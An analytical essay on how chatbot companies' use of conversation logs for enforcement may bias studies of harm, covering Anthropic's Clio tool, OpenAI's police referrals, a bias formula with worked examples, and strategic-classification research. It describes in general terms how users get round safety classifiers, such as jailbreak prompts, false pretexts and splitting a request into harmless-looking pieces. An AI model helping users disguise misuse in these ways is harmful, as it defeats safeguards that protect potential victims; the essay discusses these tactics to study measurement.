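# Does using AI conversation data for enforcement spoil it as a measure of harm?

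## How AI companies study conversations and enforce rules with the same tools

Companies that run AI chatbots keep records of users' conversations and use them for research and enforcement. For research, the companies, and lately a few outside scientists, study how people use the systems and count how often something goes wrong. For enforcement, the companies act against a user because of what a conversation shows, such as by warning the user, banning them or reporting them to the police. Both uses depend on software that processes conversations in bulk. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbot, has used two versions of the same program for these purposes.

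This overlap may make the research less accurate, because people who know that a conversation can make them lose their account or get the police involved may change what they type. If enough of them do, a study of the conversations will report the wrong amount of harm even when the software sorts every conversation correctly. How likely this is depends partly on how closely research and enforcement are connected in practice and how much of that connection users can see.

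### What the logs hold and why researchers want them

A conversation log is the stored text of an exchange between a user and a chatbot, together with details such as the account and the time. Researchers want logs because they record users' behaviour directly, often on matters that people would not raise in public. Surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit, and tests before a system's release find only the problems that the testers thought to look for.

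For the same reason, companies long published little from them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Anthropic, lists four obstacles: users' privacy, the strain on staff who would have to read distressing material, the fear of revealing information about customers to competitors, and the volume of messages, which runs to millions a day.

Outsiders can study public collections of conversations, but these are a poor guide to ordinary use. The best known, WildChat, holds about a million exchanges from people who received free access to OpenAI's models through a website that recorded their conversations. Anthropic (2026), in a post on opening its data to outside researchers, described such collections as skewed toward casual use. Tamkin and colleagues found that WildChat contained many requests for image-generation prompts. A second collection, LMSYS, contained more attempts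 to test the models' abilities and limits. Measuring how often ordinary customers ask for help with fraud requires studying the providers' own logs, and the providers also ban accounts.

### How Clio sorts conversations

Conversation analytics means using software to summarise, sort and count users' conversations with an AI system. Anthropic does this with a tool called Clio, which it described in December 2024 and had renamed Anthropic Insights by August 2026. The tool is meant to find patterns across a very large number of conversations without anyone having to read them.

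A run begins with a sample, usually a random draw of Claude conversations. An AI model reads each conversation and answers a fixed set of questions, which Anthropic calls facets, such as what task the user wanted done. An ordinary program can answer some of these without an AI model, such as how many messages the conversation contains.

Clio next converts each written answer into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, uses these numbers to sort the answers into clusters. The analyst sets the number of clusters, which can run to thousands. A model uses examples from each cluster to write a title and a short description. Clio then combines the clusters into progressively broader groups, so that an analyst can start from a few dozen headings and work down.

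In one of the paper's examples, from WildChat, a user wanted a caption for a short video about why small businesses should use video marketing. Clio summarised the request in a sentence and put it in a group titled "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics", under a top-level heading on digital marketing. An analyst sees only the headings, their sizes and any other data the run collected, such as the language of the conversations or the share that Claude refused. Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost at $48.81 for 100,000 conversations, or about a twentieth of a cent each, so cost is not a major barrier to analysing every user's conversations.

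To test Clio, Anthropic had a model write 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put 94% of them under the right broad heading. On a second artificial set, about harmful subjects such as drug manufacturing, accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the models' evasiveness about such material and partly to overlapping categories. The lower figure is the relevant one for measuring harm, but it may still overstate Clio's accuracy on real conversations, because real users may disguise harmful requests to avoid losing their accounts and the model that wrote the test conversations had no such reason to do so.

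The design of a run can also raise the count. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns researchers that if a question forces Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one, however trivial, and the results will overstate how often problems occur. The model's instructions for writing cluster titles also lean towards harm, with clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour "slightly preferred". A figure from this tool can therefore be too high or too low even before users change their behaviour.

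### The research version and the safety version

When Anthropic runs Clio for research, four safeguards keep users' private details from the analyst. The model that summarises each conversation is told to leave out private details. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. The model that describes the clusters is also told to leave out private details, and another model then reads the descriptions and deletes any cluster that still contains some. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private data in the final clusters.

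According to the 2024 paper, safety runs drop both the minimum cluster size and the final audit, and Anthropic can link the results back to individual accounts. A small number of authorised staff may see the results. Tamkin and colleagues write that the company wants to identify the accounts that break its rules and act against them. A minimum cluster size hides small groups of users, which are often what an investigator is looking for.

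The difference limits research in a way that has nothing to do with users' reactions. Tamkin and colleagues concede that Clio is of little use for rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. The minimum sizes in research runs add to this problem, so the version that produces public figures is less able to detect the rarest and possibly gravest conduct.

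The paper describes three uses of the safety version. In the first, Clio grouped conversations from many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on one topic. No single conversation broke a rule, but staff looked into the accounts, concluded that they were a coordinated spam operation, and removed them. In the second, many accounts used an identical, elaborate prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic generally does not remove an account for one such violation, but it removed these because they were acting together. In the third, a group of accounts was reselling access to Claude. Anthropic also ran Clio on conversations about American politics in the months before the 2024 elections and removed some accounts, mostly for producing campaign material.

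In each of the three network cases a person reviewed the suspicious cluster before the company acted. Tamkin and colleagues state that Anthropic takes no automatic action on the strength of Clio's clusters alone, since a cluster can sweep in people who have done nothing wrong. They had evidence that automated flags go astray. When they compared Clio's results with those of Anthropic's separate safety classifiers, the programs that flag harmful conversations, they found the classifiers objecting to requests for help with résumés, to ordinary programming questions about security, and to the combat statistics of creatures in Dungeons & Dragons. The classifiers also let a good deal through. In a cluster of "unconstrained" role-play on sensitive themes they flagged 31% of conversations. Anthropic treats such gaps as a guide to improving the classifiers, so Clio sharpens enforcement even when it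 leads to no ban. (An account that Anthropic removes also stops contributing to later samples, a separate source of error.)

Information also passes from research to enforcement. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups design studies of Claude conversations but gave them access only to the aggregated results. Some of the categories in those results described people breaking Anthropic's rules, for example by seeking guidance on a prohibited activity. Anthropic wrote that it routinely shares aggregated data on such violations with its Safeguards team, which enforces the rules, for review.

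The team receives aggregated results, a description of a pattern and a count with no account attached, so a conversation in a research sample does not directly expose its author. But investigators could learn from the description what to look for, and the safety version of the tool can connect a pattern to accounts. Anthropic has not described using research findings this way, and it would be wrong to assume that it does so routinely, but a worried user cannot rule it out.

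Readers who look can find the main facts in Anthropic's policies. The usage policy says that a Safeguards team monitors for violations and that the company may throttle, suspend or end a user's access. ConductAtlas' *Safeguards Team Monitoring and Enforcement* reproduces the clause. Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* promises that research runs give employees no access to raw conversations and never analyse an individual's behaviour. Its last paragraph discloses that safety work uses "a different version of Clio", whose results staff can trace to accounts. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, a short summary of its July 2026 privacy changes, covers age and identity checks and taking part in research studies, but doesn't mention Clio or enforcement.

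Probably few people read any of this. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) reports that most respondents to a survey of chatbot use did not know that companies can train models on their conversations, or that they could opt out. People who don't know this are unlikely to know about safety runs. Tamkin and colleagues nevertheless list damage to users' trust among the risks of their own system, because some people may find its existence invasive, and they propose openness as the remedy. Openness is honest, but it also makes users more likely to know they are being watched, and they would have to know this before they changed their behaviour in ways that could distort the figures.

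### From automated flag to police report at OpenAI

Users are more likely to learn about enforcement from the news, and much of that news concerns OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI's post *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) explains how a conversation can lead to a ban or a call to the police.

OpenAI first uses automated systems to flag conversations and accounts. These systems include classifiers, blocklists, hash matching, which recognises copies of known files, and AI models that reason about the text. A trained reviewer then reads the flagged material alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer may dismiss the flag, send the case on for closer review, or find a violation. If the violation warrants a ban, OpenAI disables the account, may ban the same person's other accounts, and tries to stop them from opening new ones. The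 user can appeal.

Most cases go no further, but where reviewers see signs of serious real-world harm, OpenAI investigates more deeply and assesses the risk against structured criteria. It notifies the police when conversations point to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. The user does not have to mention a target, a weapon and a date, because someone planning violence may never put all three into a chat. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed 'Dangerous'* quotes OpenAI as saying it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

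Flexible criteria make sense for preventing violence, but they leave users unable to tell what could get them reported to the police. People at OpenAI have also disagreed about when to report. According to The Next Web (2026), some employees wanted to alert Canadian police to the account of the person who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge attack, but the company's leaders chose only to ban it. This uncertainty gives people who write crime fiction or vent their anger some reason to avoid saying anything that might be reported.

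On 30 October 2026, in a post titled *Community safety report and new protections for teens*, OpenAI disclosed that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of the year. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no figure for an earlier quarter, no breakdown by country or type of threat, and no count of arrests. OpenAI also didn't give the number of users or conversations from which the referrals came, which is needed to calculate a rate.

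OpenAI linked to two news reports to support its claim that referrals disrupt violent plots. One was about a farmer from Espírito Santo, Brazil, who allegedly talked with ChatGPT for two months about murdering his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man denies guilt through his lawyer, who also objects that investigators received his messages without ChatGPT's replies. According to Rijo, he spent 54 days in custody and left on 13 August. He was therefore arrested around 20 June, before the third quarter began, so the case was probably not one of the 200.

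The same post announced a more visible kind of enforcement. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when someone seems to be fixating on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such endings. Far more people will presumably have a chat closed than will hear from the police. Those users will know at once that the system reacted to something they typed, and can try wording it differently. *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that OpenAI has not published how many chats it ends or how many accounts it pauses or bans. The company plans to release its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026.

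Reports of child sexual abuse material go through a separate channel and are far more numerous. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page counts 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such material, between January and June 2026. The gap between that number and 200 reflects different rules about what a company must report and different means of detecting it, so it does not measure how common the two kinds of wrongdoing are.

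### Who does the harm in a harm study

A harm study estimates how often conversations involve misuse by the user or harm to the user. Misuse and harm to the user should be treated separately because someone planning a fraud and someone developing a delusion have different reasons to hide things from a chatbot.

In both kinds of study, researchers want to know the prevalence, the true share of conversations or people with the problem, but they first get a measured rate, the share that a classifier flags. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) shows how much the two can differ. It studies mild wrongdoing by users: hostility toward the assistant and jailbreaking, which means wording a request to get around the system's safeguards. The study ran two detectors, a list of telltale words and phrases and a commercial-style moderation filter for toxic content.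 At least one of them flagged 4.96% of users' messages, or 3.00% on a narrower definition of mistreatment. The researchers then checked samples of the flagged messages. Of those flagged only by the moderation filter, 8.1% were actually hostile toward the assistant, compared with 35.0% of those flagged by both detectors. Correcting for false flags lowered the estimate to 0.90% of messages, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.82% to 0.99%.

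So the same data could have supported a headline figure of 5% or 1%. The correction can also only lower the figure, because it removes messages that the detectors flagged wrongly but doesn't add hostile or manipulative messages that both detectors missed. Those missed messages would become more common if users learned to phrase things more carefully.

The rate of jailbreaking also depends on whether researchers count users or messages. In the 2025 survey, a quarter of regular chatbot users admitted to having tried it, often out of curiosity or for fun. That is compatible with jailbreak attempts making up under 1% of messages, since a person who tried once and then sent a thousand ordinary messages counts fully in the survey but barely raises the rate in the logs.

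The most prominent recent estimate of harm to users themselves comes from Anthropic. *How often do AI chatbots lead users down a harmful path?* (Orland, 2026) describes a study of 1.5 million Claude conversations that looked for "disempowering patterns", in which the chatbot leads a user toward harmful actions or false beliefs. The most common severe pattern, a distortion of the user's picture of reality, appeared in roughly 1 conversation in 1,300, according to The Biggish's *Anthropic finds AI assistants distort reality in 1-in-1,300 conversations, rates climbing*. That would be about 1,150 conversations in the sample. Because the number is so small, the measured rate would have dropped by a quarter or more if a few hundred of those users had not told Claude their stranger beliefs, with nobody any better off.

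People at risk may also have reason to fear enforcement, because some of them may pose a risk to others. A teenager who talks about violence, for example, may be both in danger and a danger to others. In rare cases, OpenAI alerts parents when its systems and reviewers detect signs of acute distress in a teenager's linked account. Since July 2026, it has also alerted them when it closes such an account over violence. A sixteen-year-old may keep quiet more out of fear that a parent will be told than out of fear of a ban.

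Some company publications look like studies of harm but can't be used as such. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes espionage, extortion and fraud that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and presents these as the most notable cases, not typical ones. An earlier Anthropic analysis covered 832 banned accounts, of which 560, or 67%, had used AI for tasks such as writing malware, according to Blockchain.News' *67% of Banned Accounts Used AI for Cyberattacks, Says Anthropic*. That figure is a share of accounts Anthropic had already banned, so it doesn't measure how many users write malware.

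### Four ways users may respond

If a chatbot's users read about an arrest like the one in Brazil and conclude that the company is watching, some will carry on as before. The others may respond in ways that look alike in the logs but mean different things.

*Deterrence* is a real fall in harmful behaviour caused by the threat of enforcement. For example, a man who has been using the chatbot to write scam emails gives up scamming, so the measured rate and the actual harm both fall.

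*Concealment* means continuing the behaviour on the same service while disguising it or leaving out what would reveal it. The scammer tells the chatbot that he is training bank staff to recognise fraud, or asks for the email one harmless-looking paragraph at a time. Tamkin and colleagues list both possibilities among Clio's limits, noting that a user's real intent may differ from the stated one and that misuse may be spread across several requests.

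A *chilling effect* occurs when people avoid lawful activity for fear of being watched or punished. For example, a novelist might stop asking how poisons work, or a woman frightened by violent thoughts she has no wish to act on might decide not to mention them. The woman may be one of the people a study of at-risk users was meant to count.

*Exit* means leaving the studied sample by quitting the service, switching to another or opting out of data use, which can be as easy as changing a setting. For one of the outside studies in 2026, on Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, the company drew conversations only from consumer users who had agreed to let it train models on their data, so the study excluded anyone who had declined. Exit is also easy to mistake for deterrence. If the scammer switches to a model that runs on his own computer, he stops appearing in the provider's logs, just as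 he would if he had stopped scamming, but his victims still receive the emails.

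## How a change in behaviour changes the measured rate

Deterrence, concealment, chilling effects and exit each change a different part of the calculation behind a measured rate. A short formula shows how large the resulting error can be and whether it makes the rate too high or too low. The formula is simplest if every user has exactly one conversation, because the share of conversations that are harmful then equals the share of users who have a harmful conversation. "Harmful" here covers both misuse and harm to the user.

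### The formula

m = [p × a × s + (1 − p) × b × f] ÷ [p × a + (1 − p) × b]

- m is the measured rate, the share of studied conversations that the classifier flags.
- p is the prevalence of harm among all potential users, including those who have left the service or opted out of data use.
- a is the share of harmful users who stay in the sample, and b is the share of all other users who stay.
- s is the sensitivity, the probability that the classifier flags a harmful conversation after users have done whatever they do to disguise it.
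- f is the false-positive rate, the probability that it flags a harmless one.

The first bracket adds up the flagged conversations, both the harmful ones that stay in the sample and get caught and the harmless ones that stay and get flagged by mistake. The second bracket adds up all the conversations left in the sample.

If nobody leaves, a and b both equal 1 and the formula becomes m = p × s + (1 − p) × f, which medical researchers use for imperfect diagnoses. In an example from *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research*, 10% of patients have a condition, and a test catches 70% of cases but wrongly flags 10% of healthy people. The measured rate would be 16%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies the same formula to AI models that grade text, which is close to what a classifier does in a harm study.

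Deterrence lowers p, concealment lowers s, and exit lowers a, b or both. A chilling effect can affect more than one variable. If a novelist stops asking how poisons work, a study of misuse loses a harmless conversation that the classifier might have flagged, so f falls. If a woman frightened by her own violent thoughts stops mentioning them, a study of users at risk still includes her conversation, but nothing in it reveals the problem, so s falls.

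### A worked example

In this invented example, a chatbot has a million potential users, and 1% of them, or 10,000 people, use it for fraud. At first everyone is in the sample. The classifier catches 80% of the fraudulent conversations and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand. That makes 8,000 correct flags and 990 false ones, for a measured rate of 0.90%. This is close to the true 1% partly by luck, because the false flags make up for some of the missed fraud.

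The company then announces that it now reports fraudsters to the police. A tenth of them give up fraud, which leaves 9,000 (p = 0.9%). Of these, 30% move to another service, so 6,300 remain (a = 0.7). A quarter of those who remain disguise their requests well enough that the classifier misses every one, which lowers the sensitivity from 0.8 to 0.6. Among harmless users, 2% leave because they dislike being watched (b = 0.98). The classifier now flags 3,780 fraudulent conversations and 971 harmless ones out of 977,480 in the sample, so the measured rate is 0.49%.

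Fraud has fallen by 10%, but the measured rate has fallen by 46%. The company could fairly say that fraudulent use of its own service had dropped by more than a third, since 3,700 fewer fraudsters are using it. But 2,700 of them are still committing fraud with another company's chatbot. Even a perfect classifier would find fraud in only 0.64% of the remaining conversations, because it has no conversations to read from the people who left.

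The table starts from the original situation and changes one thing at a time.

| Response | Measured rate | Change in measured rate | Change in actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90% | – | – |
| A tenth of fraudsters stop (p = 0.9%) | 0.82% | −9% | −10% |
| 30% of fraudsters leave (a = 0.7) | 0.66% | −26% | none |
| A quarter of fraudsters hide successfully (s = 0.6) | 0.70% | −22% | none |
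| 2% of other users leave (b = 0.98) | 0.92% | +2% | none |
| All four together | 0.49% | −46% | −10% |

Only deterrence changes the measured rate and the harm by similar amounts. If no fraudster had given up but the other three responses had stayed the same, harm would not have fallen, but the measured rate would still have dropped by 41%, almost as much as it did.

Users leaving changes the measured rate only if fraudsters and everyone else leave at different rates. If 30% of each group left, the sample would shrink but the measured rate would stay the same. A company's total loss of users is therefore a poor guide to the size of the bias. In real logs, using the service less has a similar effect to leaving. If all the fraudsters halved their use, a random sample of conversations would look as though half the fraudsters had left.

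### Rare harms and false flags

The measured rate depends more on false flags when the harm is rarer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform Pinterest has an AI model label a daily sample to estimate the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. When the true share is 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the flags wrong.

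This can make a figure look more robust than it is. If only 0.1% of the users in the example were fraudsters, the same four responses would cut the measured rate by 23% instead of 46%. The drop would be smaller because more than half of the original flags were mistakes, set off by harmless users who barely changed their behaviour.

Chilling effects also matter more when fraud is rare. Suppose novelists, nurses and security researchers avoid enough sensitive topics to halve the false-positive rate, while the amount of fraud stays the same. The measured rate would fall by about 6% if fraud were at 1%, but by 28%, from 0.18% to 0.13%, if fraud were at 0.1%.

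A very low measured rate may also mean only that the classifier is missing most of the harm. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an AI model checked the conversations of automated transaction agents for defects and caught roughly a fifth of the defect patterns. On one set of conversations, it reported no defects. No statistical correction can recover the true rate from a count of zero, and a near-zero rate from a checker this weak is uninformative. Those agents were not trying to hide anything, and users who conceal harm well could lower a much better classifier's detection rate towards that level.

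### When the error runs upward

Enforcement can also make harm look more common than it is. If a fifth of harmless users left the chatbot in the example and every fraudster stayed, the measured rate would rise from 0.90% to 1.10%. This could happen if the announcement mostly frightened people who had done nothing wrong, while the fraudsters assumed nobody would catch them.

Better detection can also raise the measured rate while fraud falls, and a company that uses classifiers to decide whom to ban has good reason to keep improving them. If sensitivity rises from 0.8 to 0.95 while a tenth of the fraudsters give up, the measured rate rises by 6%, to 0.95%, and the policy appears to have failed even though it reduced fraud. Switching the AI model used for detection could be enough to raise the measured rate, since Dobi and colleagues found double-digit differences between models in the share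 of violations they caught.

Criminologists have studied this problem. Levitt (1998), in *The Relationship Between Crime Reporting and Police*, pointed out that hiring more police may lead victims to report more crimes, because they think the police are more likely to solve them. Recorded crime would then understate how much the extra officers reduced crime. Vollaard and Hamed (2012), in *Why the Police Have an Effect on Violent Crime After All*, compared police records with a survey of victims in 21 areas of England and Wales from 2001 to 2008. They found that more police reduced crime but also increased the share of violent crime that the police recorded. In an earlier version, *The Effect of Police on Recorded Crime* (2009), they traced the bias to changes in how the police recorded violence, not to victims reporting more of it. The closest parallel in a harm study is a company that changes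 its classifier while tightening enforcement.

Looser thresholds can also raise the figure. After a scandal, a company might set its classifier to flag more doubtful cases. If that doubled the false-positive rate in the example, the measured rate would rise to 1.00%. With fraud at 0.1%, it would rise by more than half. For this reason, Dobi and colleagues treat sudden increases as suspect. They relabel the same sample and send the most influential cases to human experts before accepting that anything has changed.

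### Misuse and users at risk

In a study of misuse, this probably biases the measured rate downward. Fraudsters have more to lose from a ban or a police report than other users do, so they have more reason to leave or disguise what they're doing. Both a and s fall, and b falls less. Better detection could outweigh this, but only if the improvement were large.

The effect of enforcement on the measured rate is harder to predict in studies of users at risk. The threat of a ban doesn't stop anyone from being suicidal or delusional, although an alert that brings help might. If the rate drops after a company tightens enforcement, deterrence probably isn't the reason. Whether people hide a problem depends partly on whether they think they have one. Someone who is losing touch with reality may see nothing to hide, and may be too attached to the chatbot to leave it. Teenagers worried about an alert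 to their parents are more likely to keep quiet.

The errors can also cancel out. Suppose 0.1% of users are at risk and the classifier is as accurate as at the start of the fraud example, so the measured rate is 0.18%. News of police referrals then leads a tenth of the people at risk to stop mentioning their problems, and a tenth of all other users to stop using the service. The measured rate is still 0.18%, so a researcher could not tell from it that the study was now missing more of the people it was meant to find.

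### Levels and trends

A constant error distorts the trend less than a changing one. Suppose exit and concealment in the fraud example had settled at their later values years ago, and fraud then fell from 1% to 0.9%, a drop of 10%. The measured rate would fall from 0.53% to 0.49%, a drop of 8%. Both measured figures are only a little over half the true rate, so they would be a bad basis for estimating how many fraudsters there are, but they would show the trend fairly well.

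If enforcement tightens between the two measurements, the measured trend is wrong too, and can even show a fall when fraud has risen. If fraud had risen by a tenth, to 1.1%, while fraudsters began leaving and hiding as in the example, the measured rate would still have fallen from 0.90% to 0.57%. The company could have published this fall as proof that police reports work. Comparisons between companies can mislead in the same way, because a strict company may drive its fraudsters to a lenient one and then report less fraud.

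Police statistics show how far detection can shift over time. According to the Police Foundation's *Crime is up* (2018), the share of reported thefts from the person that police in England and Wales recorded fell from 0.67 in 2002/3 to 0.5 in 2014/15, then rose to 0.75 by 2016/17. If victims had reported the same number of thefts in 2014/15 and 2016/17, the official count would still have risen by half. *Conflicting trends in violent crime* examines seven possible reasons why police figures for violent crime have risen while the national victim survey has shown a fall.

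Partway through the six months covered by OpenAI's first Community Safety Report, the company publicised its police referrals and its plan to close some chats about violence. Users may have changed their behaviour in response. A single rate for the six months would average over any such change, and a lower rate in the later months might reflect concealment rather than less harm.

### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

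In the 1970s the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to track. This general problem is known as Campbell's law. One of his examples was the clearance rate, the share of crimes that a police force solves. Under pressure to raise it, some officers didn't record complaints until they had solved them. Burglars could get lighter sentences by confessing to extra burglaries, possibly including ones they hadn't committed.

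Campbell also observed that people in the Chicago area trusted census figures more than vote counts, although officials guarded the vote counts far more carefully. He thought people were right to trust the census more, because jobs, money and power depended on the votes, while very little had depended on the census until recently.

The British economist Charles Goodhart reached a similar view while working at the Bank of England. The Bank had found a stable relationship between the amount of money in the economy, incomes and interest rates, and used it to argue for lifting direct controls on lending. Banks then began competing harder for deposits, and within a couple of years the relationship broke down. At a conference in 1975 Goodhart made a joke, now known as Goodhart's law, that a statistical regularity will collapse whenever a government relies on it for control.

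The two laws differ in their assumptions about what people know. The police officers in Campbell's example knew that their superiors were watching the clearance rate, and they produced the figure themselves. Most chatbot users don't know what misuse rate a company publishes and have no reason to care about it, though they do care whether the classifier flags their own conversations. Campbell's law therefore fits the company better than its users, since a company that regulators judge by its misuse rate has a motive to choose definitions that keep the rate low.

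Goodhart's law only requires that people respond to new rules. It didn't matter whether the banks had ever seen the Bank's equation. For a chatbot, the regularity is the link between certain wording and fraud. That link weakens once people learn that the wording gets them banned.

### Models of people who respond to a classifier

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) expresses these ideas mathematically as a game between two players. A designer publishes a classifier, and a person who sees it can change their own data, at a cost, before being judged. In the paper's example, a school admits pupils partly by the number of books at home, which predicts success until parents learn of the rule and acquire books nobody reads. Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so a person who would otherwise be rejected changes their data if they can get in at a cost of less than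 2. The designer tries to classify people correctly by their original data, much as researchers studying harm want to know what users are really doing.

Disguising a request hurts a fraudster mainly by making the chatbot's answer less useful. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network, and noted that spammers can't easily remove a link to malicious software, because the message is useless without it. By the same logic, someone who needs a polite email for a scam should find it easy to hide their purpose, while someone whose request is plainly dangerous should find it hard. Sensitivity would then fall more for some kinds of misuse than for others, and a study could rank them in the wrong order.

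The model assumes that people know the classifier exactly. Chatbot users know at most the written rules and what they can infer from a warning or a closed chat. Hardt and colleagues doubt that a classifier can stay secret, since information leaks and outsiders can learn from outcomes. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) studies people who can only estimate a hidden classifier, and shows that a designer who expects them to respond to the real one can be misled. Some chatbot users will overestimate what the company catches and stop raising harmless subjects, while others will underestimate it and carry on as before. Their response will depend on rumours and news stories as well as on the software.

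Most such models let people change their data but not stay away. *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (Horowitz, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) studies job candidates who decide whether to apply. The candidates don't know the screening rule. They know only a published figure for their group, the share of people passing the screening who turned out to be qualified. They apply if that share is high enough to make the test that follows worth taking. In a constructed example, the screening rule's accuracy among applicants could be higher than, lower than or the same as its accuracy in the whole population, depending on how common qualified people were in one of the groups. People leaving a chatbot can similarly make the measured rate of harm too high or too low.

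*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) lets the data depend on the model in use, writing D(θ) for the data that result when someone deploys a model with settings θ. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Police sent to places where crimes are forecast may prevent them. The paper makes no assumption about what people know or want, so the borrower and the potential offender need not know that a model exists. Strategic classification is a special case of this framework.

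Perdomo and colleagues assume that a small change to the model has a limited effect on the data, and that the same model always produces the same data. These assumptions replace the ones about knowledge. If that effect is small enough and the measure of error is mathematically well behaved, repeated retraining settles on a stable model, meaning one that would not change if it were retrained on its own data. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the guarantee of stability to a much wider range of problems.

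Both assumptions look doubtful for chatbots. News of a single arrest can change what people type even if the classifier stays the same, and a slightly lower threshold for calling the police could frighten many users. A stable classifier also doesn't guarantee a correct estimate of harm. Even if the fraud classifier in the worked example became the best possible one for the 977,480 conversations still in the sample, retraining it on them would never reveal the 2,700 fraudsters who had gone elsewhere.

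## What companies remove from the data and what enforcement adds

Even if no user has heard of enforcement, it can distort a harm study. A company may remove banned accounts from the data before researchers count anything, and with them many of the conversations the researchers are looking for. The company's own counts of bans and reports don't make up for the missing data, because they tend to rise when the company searches harder. But the staff who investigate accounts also learn things that nobody could learn from a sample of conversations.

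### Who is missing from OpenAI's usage data

Since February 2026, OpenAI has published regular figures on ChatGPT use under the name Signals. According to the February 2026 version of OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, the figures came from 100,000 messages per month from July 2024 to December 2025. OpenAI left out users who had opted out of model training, users who gave their age as under 18, conversations users had deleted, and everything from deactivated or banned accounts.

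Signals uses the same classifications as an earlier study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which described its sample of conversations as "representative". OpenAI says it sampled messages differently for the two projects but mentions no difference in whom it excluded, so the study probably left out the same groups as Signals.

The exclusion of banned accounts is easy to miss. In a report on the project, OpenAI (2026) described the exclusion of minors and people who had opted out of training as protecting users, and did not mention bans. *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, October 2026) replaced the description of the method with a link to a data dictionary. OpenAI's method summary in the first version of that dictionary gave the age limit but not the other three exclusions.

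None of this matters much for a study of ordinary use. Signals sorts messages into topics such as writing and technical help, and has no category for harm, so a request for a scam email would probably count as writing. Suppose the data left out banned accounts that sent 1% of all messages, and half of those messages were writing requests, compared with 28% for everyone else. Including them would raise the share of writing from 28% to 28.2%. Leaving them out would distort a fraud study far more, because much of the fraud would be in the missing 1%.

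In the fraud example from earlier, the classifier caught 8,000 of the 10,000 fraudsters and wrongly flagged 990 other people. Suppose reviewers check every flag, ban the 8,000 and clear the 990. A researcher then runs the same classifier on the remaining accounts. It flags the same 990 people and misses the same 2,000 fraudsters. The measured fraud rate falls from 0.90% to 0.10%, and every flag is wrong, although nobody changed their behaviour. The effect should be smaller in real studies, since companies don't ban everyone they catch and researchers may use a different classifier, but the sample will still be missing the cases that are easiest to detect.

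Removing a banned account's past conversations can also create a false trend. Suppose that in January 2026 a company samples conversations from each of the previous 18 months, and that it has been banning a tenth of the remaining fraudsters every month. Only 15% of the people who committed fraud in July 2024 would still be in the data, compared with 90% of those who did so in December 2025. Fraud would appear to have risen sixfold even if it had stayed the same. Drawing each month's sample as soon as the month ended would avoid this.

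Deleted conversations probably lower the measured rate too. Some people delete conversations to be tidy, but people who asked for help with a crime, or who regret what they told the chatbot during a crisis, have more reason to do so than people who asked for a recipe.

The effect of training opt-outs is harder to guess. Fraudsters may opt out to protect themselves, but so may lawyers and doctors who discuss sensitive matters for good reasons.

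Leaving out minors probably makes little difference to a fraud study, but it would remove many of the people who matter most to a study of self-harm. The exclusion also depends on what users say about themselves, so a fifteen-year-old who claims to be twenty stays in the data as an adult.

Signals has two further limits as a source on harm. First, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only plans that individuals manage themselves. It excludes business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, which someone writing malware might prefer. Second, OpenAI rounds the published shares to three decimal places, so any share between about one message in 2,000 and one in 670 appears as 0.001. Anthropic found severe distortions of reality in 1 conversation in 1,300. If Signals did track harm, a problem that rare could nearly double without changing the published figure.

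### What Anthropic withheld from outside researchers

In its 2026 pilot with three outside research groups, Anthropic edited some of the results before giving them to the researchers. It shared most of the categories that described people breaking its rules, because it thought the public should know about misuse, but it altered or removed categories that described how users got around Claude's safeguards. These edits affected less than 5% of categories and conversations in each study, and Anthropic told the researchers which categories it had changed and why.

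A gap of that size can't affect a study of ordinary use much. The Stanford group found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations, and the missing conversations could change that figure by only a few percentage points. But each group studied roughly 250,000 conversations, so a limit of 5% allows as many as 12,500 to be missing. If a type of misuse occurred in 1% of conversations, every instance could be among them.

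Anthropic has a good reason to withhold these categories, since publishing a working method of evasion would teach it to others. But they are also the best evidence of how users disguise their requests, so withholding them makes it harder for outside researchers to estimate how much misuse the classifiers miss.

### Counts that grow with detection

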